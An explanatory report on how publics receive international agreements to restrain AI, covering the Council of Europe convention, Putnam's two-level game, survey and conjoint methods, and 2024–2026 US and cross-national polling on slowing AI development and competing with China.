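# How the public receives international agreements to restrain AI

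## What AI restraint agreements are and how public reactions to them are measured

An AI restraint agreement is an agreement between states that limits the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI). It may set a shared minimum rule or go as far as to pause the development of more capable systems. Each government that negotiates an agreement must also get it accepted at home by the legislature, the companies that must obey it and eventually voters. An agreement's reception is how a country's public responds to it, whether through approval, indifference, protest or votes.

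A deal that leaders reach abroad can stall or fail at home. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on AI. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, it was the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI, and the EU and 11 states from outside the organisation, including the United States, helped to draft it. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed. But in September 2026, two years after it opened for signature, the convention had no legal force, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It needs five ratifications, the formal acts by which signatories become full parties, and at least three must come from Council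 of Europe members. Only the EU had deposited one. Before it could, the European Parliament had to vote in favour, which it did by 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, and the member states' governments then had to approve the convention in the Council of the EU.

Portfolio offers two reasons for the delay. Signing is often easier than the domestic work that follows, which can include a parliamentary decision, consultation between ministries, a legal review and new national rules. Governments may also hesitate because entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out. Neither reason involves public opposition, so the delay is not evidence that the public dislikes the convention.

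### What an agreement limits, whom it binds and how firmly

A deployment restraint limits the release or use of existing AI systems. In November 2026, for example, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

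A development restraint limits the building or training of more capable AI systems. Most proposals of this kind set thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They use compute because inspectors can detect and count the chips used for training, and because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Many of the proposals would require safety tests or audits above the threshold, some would reserve larger models for a joint international laboratory, and a few would prohibit development above a second, higher threshold.

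A cap on compute is also weaker than a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that models would keep improving under a cap, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. A pause is meant to stop that improvement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause the most advanced development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Such inspections are a form of verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs "limits" could have any of these arrangements in mind, or no specific arrangement.

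Governments can bind themselves, or they can collect promises from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made voluntary commitments on the safety of their most advanced models. The accord that technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, but it is domestic and commits no foreign state. Public reactions to a domestic accord, or to a company's own decision to hold back a model, are at best indirect evidence about an agreement between states, because neither involves a foreign party and so neither raises the worry that the other side will cheat or gain more.

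The loosest arrangements are talks, such as the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Voluntary rules are firmer, because states endorse a text, though they take on no legal duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which more than eighty states and organisations endorsed, the United States and China among them. A year earlier, the United States and the United Kingdom had declined to join the Paris summit's declaration. A binding treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention, creates legal duties for those that ratify it. States that have only signed a treaty have a smaller duty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires them to refrain from acts that would defeat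 the treaty's purpose.

### How public opinion reaches policy

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), the classic account of how domestic politics affects international negotiations, describes them as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents separately discuss whether to ratify it. A national leader deals with foreign counterparts at the first level and with party figures, legislators, government agencies and interest groups at the second, and a move that makes sense at one level may be ruinous at the other.

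Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, to cover both formal votes, such as the two-thirds vote a treaty needs in the US Senate, and any informal process on which an agreement depends. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund austerity but trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed even though nobody voted. Putnam includes "public opinion" among the possible actors at Level II.

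A win-set, as he calls it, is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because both sides must ratify the same text, so an amendment by either side reopens the talks. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Suppose two countries are negotiating the length of a pause in AI development. Constituents in country A will accept up to 12 months, and those in country B will accept 6 months or more, so the negotiators can settle on anything from 6 to 12 months. If opinion in A hardens and the limit there falls to 8 months, the range shrinks to between 6 and 8. This helps A's negotiator, who can truthfully say that nothing longer would pass. If the limit falls to 4 months, no deal is possible. American negotiators used this kind of leverage in the Panama Canal talks, when the Secretary of State warned the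 Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators.

Public opinion can therefore affect a deal before anyone signs it. Putnam recalls that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured an arms-for-hostages deal, and that the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. Opinion can also affect a deal at ratification, when a leader who signed in good faith may be unable to deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from deliberate cheating. In his trade examples, Congress refused to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule that US negotiators had agreed to give up, and Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato could not keep a promise on textiles that he had made to President Nixon.

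Elections can also affect whether a leader keeps an international promise. Putnam argued that leaders who fail to satisfy domestic players risk losing office. Even those who stay in office may lose the allies they need to carry out a promise. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the economist Guo Shan said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now had less room to deliver whatever he had promised Xi.

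Compliance takes longer, so public opinion has more time to affect it. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter pledged to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan quickly enacted what they had promised, but Carter's advisers, worried about voters, got the costly final step postponed until after the 1980 presidential election. An AI agreement would offer similar opportunities for delay, and Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to get its limits relaxed.

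Finally, the agreement has to survive the next government. Many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, and Finke recommends a notice period of four months for a limit on advanced AI. That is short, since about 72 per cent of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a notice period at least that long. Finke also assumes that no signatory could physically halt development in another country, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This is a fairly weak safeguard where the public at home wants to leave.

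All this assumes that politicians care what the public thinks about foreign policy, and some experimental evidence supports that assumption. The political scientists Chu and Recchia (2022) showed some British members of Parliament unpublished polling on Britain's military presence in the South China Sea. The members who saw the polling then expressed views closer to the public's than those who had not seen it. The experiment measured stated views on a military question, so it may not show how politicians would vote on an AI treaty.

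Public opposition does not always stop an agreement, though. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of how hawkish and dovish leaders make peace with rivals, stresses that even democratic leaders can get round voters by striking deals with other elites or by shaping a policy so that it is harder to hold them to account. International negotiations can also help leaders overcome opposition at home. At the Bonn summit, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public but let his partners push him into extra spending that he privately favoured and might never have got past his opponents otherwise.

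Autocratic governments also bargain with domestic groups over international agreements. Putnam notes that in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Rulers who face no competitive elections still depend on some public consent, and without election results to reveal discontent, they have reason to look for it in other ways. In 2018, for instance, Chinese officials sought public comment on how to respond to American tariffs.

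### Three strengths of backlash

A backlash is a negative response to an agreement. The mildest form is a fall in approval, when more people say they dislike the agreement or think less of the leader who made it. A stronger form is organised opposition, when companies, unions, parties or campaign groups spend money and effort to stop the agreement. The strongest is punishment at elections, when people vote against a leader or party because of the agreement.

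A poll measures only the first of these. It records what individuals think when asked, and respondents can disapprove without having to act on it. Organised opposition needs people with a large enough stake to pay for it, and they may be too few to show up in a national sample. Electoral punishment needs voters who have heard of the agreement, rank it above prices or health care, and have another candidate to support. An agreement that 55 per cent of the public mildly dislikes may pass without trouble, while one that only 15 per cent dislikes may fail if those 15 per cent include the people who have to carry it out, like the unions in Putnam's austerity example. Low approval is a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict protest or lost seats.

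### The three survey instruments

Ordinary poll questions are worded the same way for every respondent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that ran in several countries, asked respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. It also asked whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Only the second question mentions a drawback, and neither describes an agreement that a government could sign.

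Questions of this type are cheap to ask and can show how many people hold a view, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed the surveys in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and found that simple differences in terminology can yield vastly different responses. They also found no comprehensive, long-running series on attitudes to AI in the United States, which makes it hard to tell whether opinions have changed or only the questions have. Their British figures show that the answer to one question is a poor guide to the answer to another. In September 2023, 64 per cent of UK adults thought that governments internationally were doing too little to regulate AI, but in one survey 58 per cent doubted that countries can work together effectively on AI safety. Finke observes that data on public support for limits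 are sparse for most other countries.

In a survey experiment, researchers give different texts to randomly chosen groups. Suppose 1,000 people read about an AI agreement with foreign inspections and 58 per cent approve, while another 1,000 read about the same agreement without inspections and 49 per cent approve. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be alike in age, party and everything else, apart from small random differences, so the researchers can attribute the 9-point gap to the inspections. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the gap is a little over 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap is a more reliable finding than the 58 per cent, which depends on how the rest of the text describes the agreement.

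A real agreement has many terms, and testing them one by one would take many groups. In a conjoint experiment, each person instead chooses between two proposals whose features researchers vary at random, and usually makes several such choices. In an invented example, 500 people each make two choices between pairs of proposed AI agreements, for a total of 1,000 choices and 2,000 proposals. Each proposal has one of two forms of verification and one of two lengths.

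| Verification | Length | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors | 2 years | 500 | 310 | 0.62 |
| Foreign inspectors | 10 years | 500 | 290 | 0.58 |
| Each state reports on itself | 2 years | 500 | 210 | 0.42 |
| Each state reports on itself | 10 years | 500 | 190 | 0.38 |

The marginal mean of a feature is the share of times that people choose a proposal with that feature, whatever its other terms. Proposals with foreign inspectors appeared 1,000 times and were chosen 310 + 290 = 600 times, so their marginal mean is 0.60. For self-reporting it is (210 + 190) / 1,000 = 0.40. The same calculation for length gives 0.52 for two years and 0.48 for ten. Since respondents must pick one proposal from each pair, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 0.50. In this example, inspectors affect people's choices a good deal, and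 length hardly affects them.

Respondents have to choose one of the two proposals even if they detest both, so a 60 per cent result doesn't mean that 60 per cent of people support inspectors or the agreement. To learn whether people want any agreement, researchers have to ask a separate question about approval.

Many studies instead report the average marginal component effect, which is the change in support when a feature takes one value in place of a baseline value. With self-reporting as the baseline, the effect of inspectors is 0.60 − 0.40, or 20 points. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, showed that this figure can mislead when researchers compare groups of people, because the result depends on the baseline they choose. They recommend marginal means for such comparisons. For example, the marginal means among younger respondents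 might be 0.40 for no penalty for cheating, 0.50 for fines and 0.60 for trade sanctions, while all three are 0.50 among older respondents. Both groups choose proposals with fines half the time and differ only over no penalty and trade sanctions. But measured against "no penalty", fines raise support by 10 points among the young and by nothing among the old, which looks like a disagreement about fines.

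All three instruments share one large weakness. Respondents judge a hypothetical deal from a few neutral lines, before anyone has campaigned against it. They have not heard an opposition leader call it a surrender or an employer warn of lost jobs, and they face no consequences for their answers. Putnam allowed that constituents' views may change during negotiations. A campaign in favour could also raise support, so the figures measure opinion before a campaign, not at the time of a vote. Researchers often have no alternative to a hypothetical deal. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China in November 2026, he gave no details of what they would contain or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A pollster asking Americans about the terms that week would have had to use hypothetical ones.

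## How much restraint Americans say they want, and how the question changes the answer

American pollsters have mostly asked whether AI is developing too fast and whether the United States should accept slower progress to make it safer, which are simpler questions than whether to support an agreement between states. They asked often in 2026, and the answers nearly always leaned towards restraint. How far they leaned depended on how strong a restraint the question described, which alternative it offered and which drawbacks it mentioned. Many questions mention no drawbacks, others mention that progress would slow, and a few mention that China might take the lead.

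### Questions that name no cost

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had put the "too fast" share at 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Two pollsters with different samples can easily differ by 7 points, so the lower September figure doesn't show that worry eased over the summer.

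Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose every law that would slow it. Quinnipiac University asked a question closer to policy, giving adults four options for what AI companies in the US should do. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 30 per cent wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Another 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which covered the same poll. So 77 per cent favoured some restraint, but most of them wanted companies to slow down rather than stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference among Americans in a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 people, conducted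 between 16 and 18 September.

Agreement is higher when people respond to one statement at a time. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more caution in AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The second statement resembles the stop option that only 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose. The two questions cover different systems, but the format probably matters more, because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a moderate step, while the Institute's could only agree, disagree or say they were not sure.

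Majorities also favor restraint when asked about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In October, over half of US voters said they opposed companies building it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

### When the cost is slower progress

Support for AI safety rules is high even when the question mentions slower development. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 per cent supported the requirement and 9 per cent opposed it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports an earlier Gallup survey that stated the drawback of each option. In that survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, 9 per cent wanted the fastest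 possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. *Trump and AI* (2026), a web survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked more bluntly whether they prioritised safety or innovation, and 76 per cent chose safety while 12 per cent chose innovation.

Many of the respondents who accepted slower development for the sake of safety may not have seen it as a sacrifice. If 64 per cent already think AI is developing too fast, slower development is a benefit to them, and only the minority who like the current pace would be giving something up. "Safety standards" are also a mild form of restraint, and people can picture whatever standards they find reasonable. Gallup did not explore which rules its respondents wanted to keep.

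### When the cost is the lead over China

Pollsters have also asked a harder question, which weighs restraint against America's position in the world. Elbalad News reports that 81 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll said safety should take priority over staying ahead in the innovation race. Fox News mentioned China by name when it polled 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December 2025. According to its report, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage risks to the US, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither poll's question stated that the US would fall behind, so a respondent could choose care and still expect the country to win.

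The polling firm Change Research raised the possibility of China taking the lead in AI when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even at that risk. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

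The Politico Poll of September 2026 found less support for restraint. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. One likely reason for the difference is that Change Research asked about "stricter rules", which need not stop development, while Politico asked about slowing down. The two polls also drew different samples five months apart, so the wording may not explain all of the difference.

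Pollsters also ask about US leadership in AI on its own, usually without mentioning trade-offs. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent gave it at least a 6, and 37 per cent gave it a 10.

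| Cost named | Poll | Question in brief | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AP-NORC, Sept 2026, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |
| None | Quinnipiac, Sept 2026, adults | What AI companies should do | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster | Elbalad News |
| None | CBS/YouGov, Sept 2026, 2,051 people | Pace of development | Slow it but do not stop it | CBS News |
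| None | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Guaranteed off switch | 86% agree, 6% disagree | AI Policy Institute |
| Slower progress | Quinnipiac, Sept 2026, adults | Independent safety standards | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University |
| Slower progress | Gallup, before 2026, adults | Keep safety rules or develop as fast as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed | Vigers and Lall |
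| Less innovation (implied) | Web survey, Sept 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Prioritise safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation | *Trump and AI* |
| Not staying ahead | Quinnipiac, Sept 2026, adults | Safety over staying ahead | 81% safety | Elbalad News |
| Not staying ahead of China | Fox News, Dec 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful approach or rapid advancement | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Fox News |
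| Losing the lead to China | Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules | Majority in favour | Swartz |
| Falling behind other countries | Politico, Sept 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk | Split | Goddard |
| None (leadership alone) | Pew, June 2026, 3,488 adults | Importance of US leadership | 43% extremely or very important | Pew Research Center |
| None (leadership alone) | RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | Importance of US leadership, 0 to 10 | 72% give 6 or more | RAND |

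Support does not fall steadily down the table, partly because each pollster describes a different restraint. The Quinnipiac figures are easier to compare because they come from a single poll. In it, 91 per cent called it important for the US to establish guardrails for AI, 86 per cent backed safety standards even if they slowed development, and 81 per cent put safety before staying ahead. Support falls by 10 points across these questions as safety requires giving up more. It falls much further when the restraint is stronger, with 30 per cent choosing to stop development until someone can evaluate its safety. The comparison is still rough, because Quinnipiac didn't vary the wording at random and the stop option was one of four.

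In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. The ban would last until research proved the systems safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. The Institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated than as a call for a ban, which seems right.

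### Why people can want both restraint and leadership

Most of the gap between Pew's 43 per cent and RAND's 72 per cent on the importance of leading in AI comes from which answers each organisation counts. Pew's figure leaves out the 34 per cent who called leadership somewhat important, and adding them brings the total to 77 per cent. RAND's figure includes everyone above the midpoint of the scale. So roughly three-quarters of Americans see some value in leading, but a good deal fewer see it as a top priority. Consistent with this, about 8 in 10 adults in AP-NORC's poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

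Most Americans who want AI restrained also want the US to lead in it. In the Gallup survey, 80 per cent would keep safety rules even if that slowed development, and 79 per cent said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent (80 + 79 − 100) must have given both answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent put safety before staying ahead and 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half gave both answers. Change Research similarly found in March 2025 that majorities favoured both stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development.

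Respondents to a CBS News survey wanted AI development to slow down, and they also wanted the US to develop AI faster than China. If both countries slowed down by the same amount, whichever was ahead would stay ahead. A mutual agreement could therefore satisfy both wishes in principle, while a slowdown by the US alone would put them in conflict.

Americans may want to lead in AI partly for reasons unrelated to China. RAND found that, controlling for sex, education and age, people who were more familiar with AI applications placed more value on American leadership. Familiarity made little difference to how much people feared Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that many Americans value leadership as a way to seize AI's opportunities, and that worries about China come from broader views of the country.

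A forced-choice question makes people rank two things they would rather have together, so it shows which they prefer but not by how much. A voter who rates safety at 9 out of 10 and leadership at 8 gives the same answer as one who rates them at 10 and 1, though the first voter might switch after seeing one campaign advertisement.

A forced choice about ceding the lead to China also assumes that the US has the lead, which few Americans believe. In Pew's survey, 12 per cent said the US was more advanced in developing AI, 36 per cent said China was, 18 per cent said the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. Anyone who thinks China is already ahead gives up little by choosing rules "even if" China leads, so these questions may be a weaker test of support for rules than they seem.

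### Do the majorities come from the wording?

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it will have valuable unintended outcomes. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. That could reflect acquiescence or a sensible view that AI can do both. Acquiescence could have inflated the 86 per cent for an off switch, but it cannot explain Gallup's 80 to 9 or Fox News' 8 in 10, because those respondents had to choose between two positions.

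The balance of opinion can even reverse when a question asks about a different use of AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 45.4 per cent expected AI in science and technology to make life better for the average person, while 34.9 per cent expected it to make life worse. When Quinnipiac asked about AI in people's day-to-day lives, 53 per cent expected more harm than good and 34 per cent expected more good than harm.

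Sponsors can also push the figures up or down. In the AI Policy Institute's main question, the option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option for no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Voters chose standards by 78 per cent to 8. Across the Institute's eight framings of federal oversight, support ranged from 59 per cent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to that 78 per cent. Even the lowest figure is a majority, but publishing only the highest would make support look stronger.

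The Institute also presents its findings in a way that favours its case. In one chart heading, it claims that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65 per cent support among Republicans, but elsewhere in the same report it puts Republican support for government-led safety standards at 61 per cent.

Poll sponsors on the other side emphasize different findings. America's New Majority Project, a political group, found in an older poll that a plurality saw China leading in AI as a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The group tells readers that the threat of China leading can weaken support for restrictions, but concedes that only a minority favor rapid development.

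Many respondents also seem to hold weak opinions. Voters polled by Fox News agreed on caution but not on who should enforce it: 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. Gallup let people pick more than one answer, and 54 per cent wanted government rules while 53 per cent wanted companies to agree on shared rules. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between the two, and they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. The format of the question can therefore affect whether the public appears to trust industry, want both or prefer government. Results also depend on whether people can say they don't know. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer on whether the US or China is ahead, a third chose it, while Fox News' split of 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 leaves hardly anyone undecided.

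Party differences also depend on the question. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought leading in AI was extremely or very important. The parties differ by only 5 points on an off switch and 7 points on whether safety or innovation comes first. Republicans and Democrats seem to want similar safeguards but to disagree about speed and rivalry, and a restraint agreement with China would involve both. In May, only 13 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies, but a voter who wants broad principles may not accept a cap on training compute.

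Even the effect of age is unclear. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast, and Fox News also found young voters more likely to favour a slower pace. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern about AI rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The polls used different questions and different kinds of sample. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random selection, while the Institute uses web panels that people choose to join.

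These findings don't measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. In May 2026 voters told Fox News that regulating AI was urgent, but it is easy to call an issue urgent without weighing it against others. In the AI Policy Institute's survey 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't show whether it would affect their own vote. Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job.

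### Firm or soft?

One reason to take the majorities at face value is that they have lasted. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found 72 per cent of voters for slowing AI development and 8 per cent for speeding it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Three years and many new models later, Quinnipiac found 77 per cent for slowing it down and 5 per cent for speeding it up. The two polls worded the question differently, but Quinnipiac has also repeated a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed between March and September 2026. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority also said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue get much the same results as the advocates.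 Few people want to speed AI up, with shares of 5 per cent in one poll, 8 or 9 per cent in others, and about 20 per cent when Fox News linked it to staying ahead of China.

A sceptic would reply that nobody has asked these people to give up anything they value. Those who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't mind slowing it down, and those who think China is ahead don't believe there is an American lead to lose. When Politico asked a question that came closer to describing a real loss, no majority favoured restraint. Support for a ban also falls by two-thirds when people are offered a milder option. And people gave these answers before any campaign against a particular restriction. Results from America's New Majority Project suggest that warnings about a Chinese lead would have some effect.

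There is firm evidence, going back to at least 2023, that slowing AI development would not go against the American public's wishes. Public opinion is less certain on the details a government would have to write into law, such as how strict the limit is, who enforces it and what happens if China doesn't follow. Answers on those points change with the options people are given, and the Politico result is a reason not to assume that a majority would still support restraint after a campaign about falling behind.

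### Few questions about an agreement

Nearly all of these questions concern American rules for American companies, or the pace of development. None of the 2026 questions above mentions a treaty or a deal with China, although other pollsters may have asked about one. In the closest question, from the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 per cent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 per cent opposed it. That support is lower than for any of the Institute's eight framings of domestic oversight, even though allies are easier partners than a rival like China.

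Gallup also asked about working with other countries, but to advance AI, not to restrain it. Forty-two per cent preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent preferred a smaller group of close allies, and 14 per cent wanted the US to work alone. Among Democrats, 58 per cent preferred the broad coalition, compared with 30 per cent of Republicans.

An AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024 asked about something closer to worldwide restraint. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 50 per cent wanted the US to use its advantage to impose safety restrictions and testing requirements that would prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 per cent preferred that the US build powerful AI as fast as possible and outpace China. But under the first option, the US would impose limits from a position of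 strength and concede nothing to China.

Polls about domestic restraint could overstate or understate support for an international agreement. Some people who reject a unilateral slowdown might accept a mutual one, because the US would not have to fall behind China. But an agreement requires trust that China will comply, and perhaps foreign inspectors in American data centres. People who tell Quinnipiac that safety matters more than staying ahead have not considered those requirements, and might reject an agreement because of them.

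## Which terms of an agreement gain or lose support

The most direct evidence on how the terms of an AI agreement affect public support comes from a conjoint experiment. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, which account for over 75 per cent of global investment in AI development. A polling firm ran the survey online between June and August 2024. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for governing AI internationally, chose one from each pair and rated their support for both. The researchers randomly varied four terms in the proposals.

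| Term | Versions |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 |
| Who leads the drafting | The US, China, the EU, the UN, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risk in general |

These versions combine into 4 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 480 possible proposals. In the six countries combined, respondents most strongly preferred a large number of participating countries. They also preferred UN-led drafts, some form of enforcement and a focus on user data.

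Gallego and colleagues presented these new results in slides that describe the pooled effects in words and ask for feedback, so the effect sizes are only approximate. The marginal means for individual countries are shown on scales from about 0.40 to 0.55, where 0.50 means that a feature makes no difference. Even a proposal with an unpopular feature therefore won roughly four choices in ten. On average, no single term eliminates support for an agreement, though an average can hide a minority who would reject, for example, anything that China drafted.

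Respondents had to pick one proposal from each pair, whether or not they supported it, so the researchers also counted the people who supported at least four of the six proposals they rated. The scale for those shares ends at 50 per cent, which suggests fewer than half did so, even among the young and the highly educated, who were somewhat more supportive. Gallego and colleagues call this considerable support. The test is demanding because the proposals combined terms at random, including some combinations that few people would want, so a well-designed agreement could win more support.

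### Who takes part

The preference for broad participation fits the finding in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that people generally prefer international to national regulation. Gallego and colleagues had expected broad agreements to be more popular, because they leave fewer countries free to ignore the rules while others bear the burden of following them.

The experiment varied how many countries took part, but not which ones. An agreement among 40 countries could leave out both the United States and China, while an agreement between those two alone would cover the leading developers. The smallest agreement tested had 40 countries, so the results don't show how people would judge a two-country deal of the kind that Washington and Beijing have discussed. Such a deal might satisfy people if they like broad agreements because they expect them to work better, but it would be less popular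 if they think that rules for the whole world need the consent of most of it.

Broad participation is also hard to achieve, because each additional party has to win acceptance for the agreement at home. This step has held up the Council of Europe's convention.

### Who drafts it

Respondents in all six countries preferred UN-led drafts, but this need not mean that they think highly of the UN. When The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,551 American citizens in February, 29 per cent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the UN and 38 per cent had very little. For the Supreme Court, 24 per cent had a great deal or quite a lot. The other drafters in the experiment were the United States, China, the EU, and India and Brazil, so the UN was the only one that did not represent a particular country or region.

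Gallego and colleagues also thought people might suspect the United States and China of serving themselves. Other surveys give this idea some support. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that about half of respondents across 25 countries thought the EU could manage AI responsibly, while fewer thought so of the United States or China. AllMind's summary, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, puts the median country's trust at 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

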